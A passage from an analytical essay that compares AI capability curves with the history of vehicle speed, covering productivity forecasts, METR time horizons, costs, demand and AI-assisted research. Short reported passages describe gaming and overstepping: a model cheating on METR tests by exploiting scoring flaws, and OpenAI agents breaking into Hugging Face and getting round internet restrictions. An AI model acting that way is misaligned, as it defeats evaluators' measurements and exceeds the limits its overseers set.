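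Cowen has moved further and now expects a radical technological change, the first since his grandmother's generation saw cars and aeroplanes arrive (Lichtenberg, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, 2026). But he predicts that AI will raise American growth only from 2% to 2.5% a year, because sectors that make up 40–50% of the economy, such as government, education and healthcare, will adapt very slowly. After twenty years, the economy would be about 10% larger than without that increase. In Microsoft's *Economist Tyler Cowen on the positive side of AI negativity* (2026), he says that unhappiness about AI can be a good sign because it means a lot is changing.

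Official forecasters expect even less. Fortune (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group, estimates a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Bloom has surveyed executives about AI's effect on their companies. In results he presented in February 2026, 91% said that AI had made no difference to their company's productivity over the past three years, but only 39% expected it to make no difference over the next three, according to notes from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). The survey doesn't show whether AI can reverse the decline in research productivity, which matters more for his earlier finding.

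Economists disagree even about how much productivity grew in 2025. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7%, about twice the average of the previous decade. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* gives about 1.9%. Part of the gap comes from the last quarter, for which Brynjolfsson's figure for annualized economic growth was 3.7% and the official estimate was 1.4%. That difference could lower growth over the year by almost 0.6 percentage points. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, by which productivity grew only 0.2%.

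A rise in productivity might not come from AI. Syverson (2026) compared industries and found mixed evidence that those using more AI had seen faster productivity growth. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the recent figures look more like those of 2009, when employers cut jobs faster than output fell, than those of the 1990s boom. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI. But they think large and lasting effects are likely.

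Early figures have misled forecasters before. From 1992 to 1998, professional forecasters expected American productivity to grow by 1.5% a year over the following decade, but it grew by 2.1–2.7%, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026). Much of the improvement did not show up in the data available at the time.

Gordon has a bet with Brynjolfsson, who wins if American nonfarm labour productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to The Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth averaged about 2% a year up to the end of 2025, so Brynjolfsson needs an average of only about 1.5% a year from then on to win. But he could win even if AI contributed little, because a good part of the growth so far came before most companies had started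 using it.

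## Do AI capability curves have the same weaknesses as the speed curve?

In 2014 the programmer Maciej Ceglowski used the speed curve to warn his own industry. His talk *Web Design*, published on his site Idle Words, imagines telling a Boeing engineer from 1965 about air travel in 2014. The engineer would have expected supersonic flights between any two cities and perhaps a base on Mars, not an airliner that looked and flew much like the 707. Ceglowski gave three reasons for the plateau: faster aircraft cost more and more, they had side effects such as the sonic boom, and the existing ones were good enough. He thought computing had reached the same point and predicted that the internet of 2060 would be recognisably the same as that of 2014. Boing Boing's *After a rush, aviation stopped "progressing"* (2015) repeated the comparison for a wider audience.

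Ceglowski's talk was about the web and computer chips, not AI. He said that Intel had abandoned a 7 GHz processor because it gave off 150 watts of heat, and that most people no longer needed very high performance. He was right about phones and laptops, but the level of performance that counts as good enough can change when a new use appears. AI companies now buy chips that use around 1,000 watts each because they have found a use for the extra performance.

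### How the two main AI curves work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known AI curve. It shows each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

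p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50% time horizon, and β a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This curve runs across tasks of different lengths and says nothing about whether progress over time will level off.

The first five horizons below come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the last two from METR's later updates. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its values for recent models by up to a fifth.

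| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many different tests. In its statistical model, each AI has an ability C, each test has a difficulty D, and the AI's score on the test is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is specific to the test. Epoch can then compare two AIs that took different tests by using other AIs that took both tests. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167.

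Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The best score on OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

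Both AI curves are envelope curves, drawn through the best results of successive models. Unlike a speed chart, they also have to combine results from successive tests. A test stops being informative once models score close to 100%, and *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the AIs of 2035.

### Where to start the curve

METR's January table gives three doubling times, each based on data starting in a different year. The last column below extends each from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025.

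| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 80 hours, or two working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 310 hours, or eight working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 2,150 hours, or a little over a working year |

The longest doubling time is 2.2 times the shortest. Starting the speed curve with Stephenson's *Rocket* instead of the Wright brothers changed its doubling time by a similar factor, 2.3. A late starting date is easier to justify here, because in 2024 AI companies began to train models to reason step by step using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. But a late start leaves few data points, and the doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89.

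The starting date also affects the claim that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own capability index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. It also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

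The shape of the curve also depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are added. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains.

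### When the test runs out

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its task set contains too few tasks that the best models fail. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Even Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours had a confidence interval from under three hours to over twelve.

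The problem became much worse in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's estimates of its horizon range from 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure, to more than 270 hours under the most lenient scoring. That gap equals about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. By comparison, rival estimates of the Pennsylvania Special's speed in 1905 differed by less than a factor of two.

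The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. If all horizons are wrong by the same factor, the growth rate doesn't change. But METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate, and the public data do not allow a test of this.

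METR released a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential in some areas but that performance was weaker on tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The title of METR's own post (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and goes on to say that they "are getting harder to measure".

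### A curve without a natural unit

Speed has a natural scale, on which the difference between 100 and 200 km/h is the same as between 200 and 300, and zero means standing still. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better, and a small gain in score may make a model much more useful or hardly matter.

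The shape of an AI curve depends partly on the choice of scale. Since 2024, the Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line while the time horizon has grown exponentially, even though both describe the same models. The apparent difference between steady and explosive progress may come from the units.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that the units are uneven within METR's curve too. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This doesn't support predictions of a slowdown, because models crossed the easy stretch first and their horizons then kept doubling at least as fast on the harder one. The horizon doubled about every 174 days from GPT-4 to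 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 113 days from there to Claude Opus 4.5.

### Test results and everyday work

A 50% horizon is a bit like a record speed, because a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR later raised the 50% figure, using new tasks. METR argues that the gap matters little for forecasting, because the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

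Outside METR's tests, they may not have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the company. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table shows the results of METR's formula, assuming every task in the first group takes 2.8 hours and every task in the second takes 5.7 hours.

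| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's curve, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks, but their success came to depend less on task length. The 80% values are less reliable because they extend the formula to tasks far shorter than those in the data.

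Naam reaches a similar figure by a different method. He estimates the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The fastest crewed vehicle was 44 times as fast as an airliner, so the gap between records and routine use is about as wide for AI as for speed.

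Part of Naam's gap comes from differences in how time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress. Still, these two problems are unlikely to explain a factor of more than 30. Naam's figures are a better guide than METR's to what a company can leave to an AI unsupervised.

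The set-up of a test can matter as much as the required reliability. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

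The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models. September's 99.9% doesn't belong on the same line as earlier results, such as July's 30%, because it came from a different set-up. Some speed charts have a similar problem, mixing speeds relative to the Earth with speeds relative to the Sun. But customers could use software similar to the set-up behind the 99.9%, unlike a record car on a dry lake bed, so that score may be the better guide to what Astra can do in practice.

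### Curves that reach infinity

The AI forecast most similar to G. Harry Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed by 1982 comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project as calling METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In one version of the scenario's timeline model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that 3.65. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 45 months.

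With h₀ as the starting horizon and T₀ as the first doubling time, the horizon after time t is

h = h₀/(1 − t/(10T₀))^6.6,

which has the same form as Stine's hyperbola. As with Stine, the assumptions about doubling times fix the date of infinity, and the current level of performance does not affect it.

A blogger known as titotal made this a central point of a long critique in June 2025. If AI can do 15-minute tasks at the start, the model takes 34 months to reach tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours). If AI can do only one-second tasks at the start, which makes it 900 times worse on this scale, the model takes 41 months, seven months longer. Under ordinary exponential growth, with the doubling time fixed at its initial value, the weaker start would add 44 months. He also objected that the curve fitted past data poorly, and that a graph the project had circulated did not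 show the curve its model used.

The forecasters accepted several of the criticisms and revised their model, but still thought growth could be faster than exponential. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also pointed out that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

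This second argument shows a real difference from speed, since no vehicle can go infinitely fast. But an infinite horizon could mean less than it seems to, because a model that succeeded on 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon and still fail four times in ten. The falling β in the OpenAI calculation is a step toward a success rate that doesn't depend on task length.

This hyperbola had less support from the data than Stine's had from the speed records up to 1961. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for AI models released from 2019 to March 2025. Doubling times have been shorter since then, which looks more hyperbolic, but a single switch to a faster exponential in 2024 would produce much the same pattern.

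Stine, however, offered no mechanism to explain his curve. Faster aircraft did not help engineers design the next ones, whereas AI models do help write the software for their successors. If METR's conclusions about Anthropic are right, this effect is already large. It would have to keep growing to produce a hyperbola, because a fixed twofold speedup would only give a steeper exponential.

Judgments of the *AI 2027* curve have changed more than once. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread read the curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, and saw GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve. No model reached four hours in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview did in early 2026, according to the chart that Naam reproduces. The original curve predicted tasks lasting months by late 2026. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice charity 80,000 Hours,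 estimated from Anthropic's index that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

On another measure, progress has been faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Zvi notes that a twofold acceleration of AI research came several months early. Mother Jones reports that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" seemed likely in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

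### Forecasts of a slowdown

People who expected AI to progress more slowly have often been wrong too. Early in 2026, a METR researcher extended the 2019–2025 trend from Claude Opus 4.5 and projected a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month after making a set of forecasts, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the ones for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". By May, METR had estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

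Greenblatt had earlier erred in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. He judged that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical rate and adjusted his forecasts accordingly.

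Nearly everyone agrees that growth will level off eventually, but fitting an S-curve does not establish when. In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted one to METR's data and concluded that progress had already passed its halfway point. They meant this mainly to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not as a forecast of their own. METR declines to fit a logistic curve because it sees no slowdown in the data from which to estimate a ceiling.

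Fitting a logistic curve to three points happened to work for speed in 1969, but it is unreliable for AI time horizons. A curve through the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 levels off at about nine hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 passed within three months. A curve through GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 has no ceiling, because the horizon grew faster in the second interval than in the first.

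A forecast of a slowdown is more useful if it gives a cause and a date. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after METR's January update, predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Companies could increase that share very quickly while it was small, but after that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as their total computing. If the time horizon is still growing tenfold a year at the end of 2027, the forecast will have been wrong.

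## Could cost or weak demand stop AI progress before physical limits do?

Airliners stopped getting faster long before engineers ran out of ways to speed them up, because passengers would not have paid enough for the time saved. They had reached an *economic ceiling*, a level at which the next gain is physically possible but costs more than buyers will pay. A company can recover the cost of the next step only if

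N(v − c) > F,

where N is the number of times customers use the improved product, v is what the improvement is worth to them each time, c is the extra cost of providing it, and F is the cost of developing it. Supersonic airliners failed this test twice over. Their fuel made c large, and so few people would pay the resulting fares that N was far too small to cover F.

For AI to stop in the same way, at least one of these would have to be true:

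- Each new level of performance costs more to run than the work is worth, and doesn't become much cheaper afterwards.
- Customers gain so little from better models that they stay with the old ones, and no new uses appear.
- The cost of developing the next model outgrows revenue, and investors stop covering the difference.

AI would also have to be of little help in making its own successors cheaper.

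### What the next model costs to build

The computing used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, so spending on training has to roughly triple each year to sustain that growth. AI companies' revenue has also roughly tripled each year, though investors still fund much of the companies' spending.

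AI companies' revenue can't keep tripling every year for long. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was nearly $70 billion in late September 2026, and Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July. If the two 2026 figures are right, five more years of tripling would bring the companies' combined revenue to about $33 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. Cunningham and colleagues include the possibility that developers could "run out of GDP" among the reasons progress might slow.

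Total investment is already growing more slowly than that. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, up 77% from 2025. For a while, the leading developers can grow faster than total investment by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that in May 2026 they still did not use most of the world's AI computing.

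Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements, no site will be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which growth should return to trend. A chart of the largest data centre's size could therefore look flat for a year even if growth has not reached a limit. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

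### Cheaper and dearer at the same time

Running costs show two opposite trends. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied each model's price per token (a word fragment that models read or write) by the number of tokens it used on a test. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell from April 2024 to November 2025, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

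| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The last interval is so wide that the price of software repairs may not have fallen at all. For the other two, better algorithms cut the price by a factor of about three each year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition explain the rest of the fall.

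Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because a small improvement in the best score may need far more computing. If a given level of performance becomes ten times cheaper to reach but the next gain needs a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed.

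Even at the low end of both ranges, running the newest model costs about 15 times as much as getting last year's best performance now. Concorde's fuel use exceeded an ordinary airliner's by a smaller factor. Customers who find last year's performance good enough therefore have a strong reason not to pay for the newest model.

Prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year (95% interval, 10% to 59%). That decline came entirely from better models arriving at similar prices, and the quality-adjusted price did not fall from January to July 2026. One would expect Zhu's estimate to show a slower decline because it covers all the models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues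 followed the cheapest way to reach each score.

The price of a finished task matters more to customers than the price of a token, because newer models often use more tokens per task. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on task prices in the November version of the paper. The data on tokens per task came from a single measurement in summer 2026, so they can't show whether the price of a task rose or fell.

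### Are the best agents too expensive to use?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated what AI costs per hour of human work. He divided the cost of attempting a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. He read the costs off a METR chart showing how the length of the tasks each model could do increased with spending.

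Each model had a lowest hourly cost, and spending beyond that point brought diminishing returns. This lowest cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. But GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, raising the cost of an attempt from about $10 to about $240. o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its abilities. These models also failed half the time at their limits, which doubles the cost of each success even if spotting the failures costs nothing.

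Ord compared the best results to Formula 1 because they show what is possible but not what is practical. He expected everyday use to fall further and further behind METR's curve. He also listed serious problems with the data. The chart included few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were only METR's estimates, which might be several times too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It concedes that small models trained to imitate large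 ones are often more brittle, and that tests may overstate their abilities.

Ord and Epoch also disagree about reinforcement learning. In another essay, Ord compared two charts from OpenAI. Using 100 times more computing to answer questions raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. With half the slope, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more training to match the first gain. Epoch thinks Ord reads too much into a few points on charts whose axes have no numbers, and notes that a better training method can double the slope.

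Both could be right about running costs. If a new ability initially costs P times as much as a person and its cost then falls by a factor of f each year, it matches the person's cost after ln P/ln f years.

| Cost at launch, relative to a person | Falling 40% a year | Falling 5-fold a year | Falling 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.2 years | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 4.5 years | 17 months | 1 year |
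| 100 times | 9 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |

Ord's point is that P may rise with every generation. Suppose it rises g-fold a year. The delay then keeps growing, and affordable ability advances at

1/(1 + ln g/ln f)

of the pace of the best models. With g between 3 and 18 and f between 5 and 10, this is between 36% and 68%. Rising costs at the frontier would make everyday AI improve more slowly than the record curve suggests, but it would not stop improving unless prices stopped falling. Concorde had no comparable help. Its fuel use per passenger hardly changed in 27 years of service.

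### Is there enough demand?

Total demand shows no sign of levelling off yet. If revenue triples in a year while the price of a given level of performance falls to a fifth, customers are buying about 15 times as much AI work of the same quality as they did a year earlier. At Zhu's slower rate of price decline, they are buying five times as much. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

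The return customers get on their spending is less clear. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed American adults found that one in five had used AI for work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%, which fits Bloom's survey of executives.

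AI coding tools have increased coding activity much more than software releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work with the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that these developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match.

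Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start out equally important, a standard production formula with that value implies that unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. The hours passengers spend on the ground were a similar bottleneck for air travel.

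The comparison fails if AI can also do the work that causes the bottleneck. A faster aircraft could not shorten the queue at check-in, but a better model may be able to review code, test it and decide what to build. It would be harder for better models to raise the flat download figures, because people have limited time for new apps. But those figures are weaker evidence about software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store.

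Demand for better models probably saturates for many individual tasks. Once a model fills in a tax return correctly, a better one adds nothing. But while a faster vehicle can never save more time than the trip takes, a better model can take on tasks that earlier ones could not do, such as research that takes weeks. American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, about a hundred times the reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. AI revenue therefore has plenty of room to grow, provided the models become reliable enough to do more of that work. Whether they do could soon become a pressing question, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing now being built could run more AI agents than the United States has workers.

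### Pauses and bans

The American ban on supersonic flight over land applied to every airline, but the AI companies that paused training in 2026 chose to do so themselves. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

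OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. The pause covered training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

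A two-week pause delays progress by about two weeks, which is hardly noticeable when the trend doubles every four months. An open-ended pause could matter much more, but a competitor that keeps going can still raise the record. The pauses would work like the supersonic ban only if a government made them binding on everyone, and the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary.

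Opposition to data centres is a closer match because, as with sonic booms, the neighbours put up with the nuisance while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. That sum would pay for about 2.2 gigawatts at Epoch's price, and is about an eighth of what the four big companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Developers can often build somewhere else, whereas an airline could not avoid flying over land between New York and Los Angeles.

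### AI that works on AI

The biggest difference from aviation is that AI helps build its own successors. Profits from one airliner could help pay for the next, but engineers still had to do all the work. If AI's help lowers the cost of the next model quickly enough, F falls just when it would have to rise for the ceiling argument to hold.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when such feedback could sustain itself, so that progress would speed up without any more people or chips. The product of three numbers has to be greater than 1:

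- The return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They put it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in research effort from a more capable model. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- The gain in capability from better algorithms. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

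Each point on the index must add at least 15% to research effort, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms would then raise research effort enough to produce another 2.7-fold improvement, and so on.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain gives the 9% figure (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). Reaching the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions and measures their productivity rather than that of research as a whole.

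Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9%, each improvement in algorithms leads to another about 0.56 times as large on a logarithmic scale. The total effect is 1/(1 − 0.56), so progress could eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help, if the numbers of people and chips kept growing at the same rate. This is a rough extension of the model, but its result is fairly close to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI.

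The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

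Others expect obstacles. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run theirs. Epoch AI argued in July that progress could be slow even after full automation, because some research steps have to follow one another. In October its newsletter said that AI could not yet automate AI research. In August 2025, forecasters with a strong record gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that the growth of effective computing, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029.

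Feedback may also depend on the spending it is supposed to replace. Past improvements in algorithms have helped most at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows. If something like this is true, AI researchers could not get around a shortage of money, power or chips. They might also speed up only the kinds of work that are easy to check, such as mathematics and code, and leave the rest of the economy waiting.

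### What to watch

The table lists signs that would help to tell a ceiling from a temporary slowdown.

| Measure | Favours a ceiling | Tells against one |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given level of performance | Stops falling for a year or more | Keeps falling at least fivefold a year |
| Customers' choice of model | Most stay with older, cheaper models | Many keep paying more for the newest |
| Revenue | Grows more slowly than the cost of training, and investors pull back | Keeps pace with the cost of training |
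| Data centres | Finished sites stand partly idle | Demand exceeds capacity |
| Software | More code, but no more use of it | Releases and use catch up with code |
| Research effort per index point | Stays well below 15% | Rises above 15% |
| Restraint | Lasting limits that bind every developer | Pauses that end within weeks |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Revenue could fall because of a recession, as airline revenue did after 2001, and data centres could stand idle because their power lines are late. The clearest sign would be customers buying more AI work while refusing to pay extra for the newest models. Airlines made the same choice when they turned down the Sonic Cruiser.
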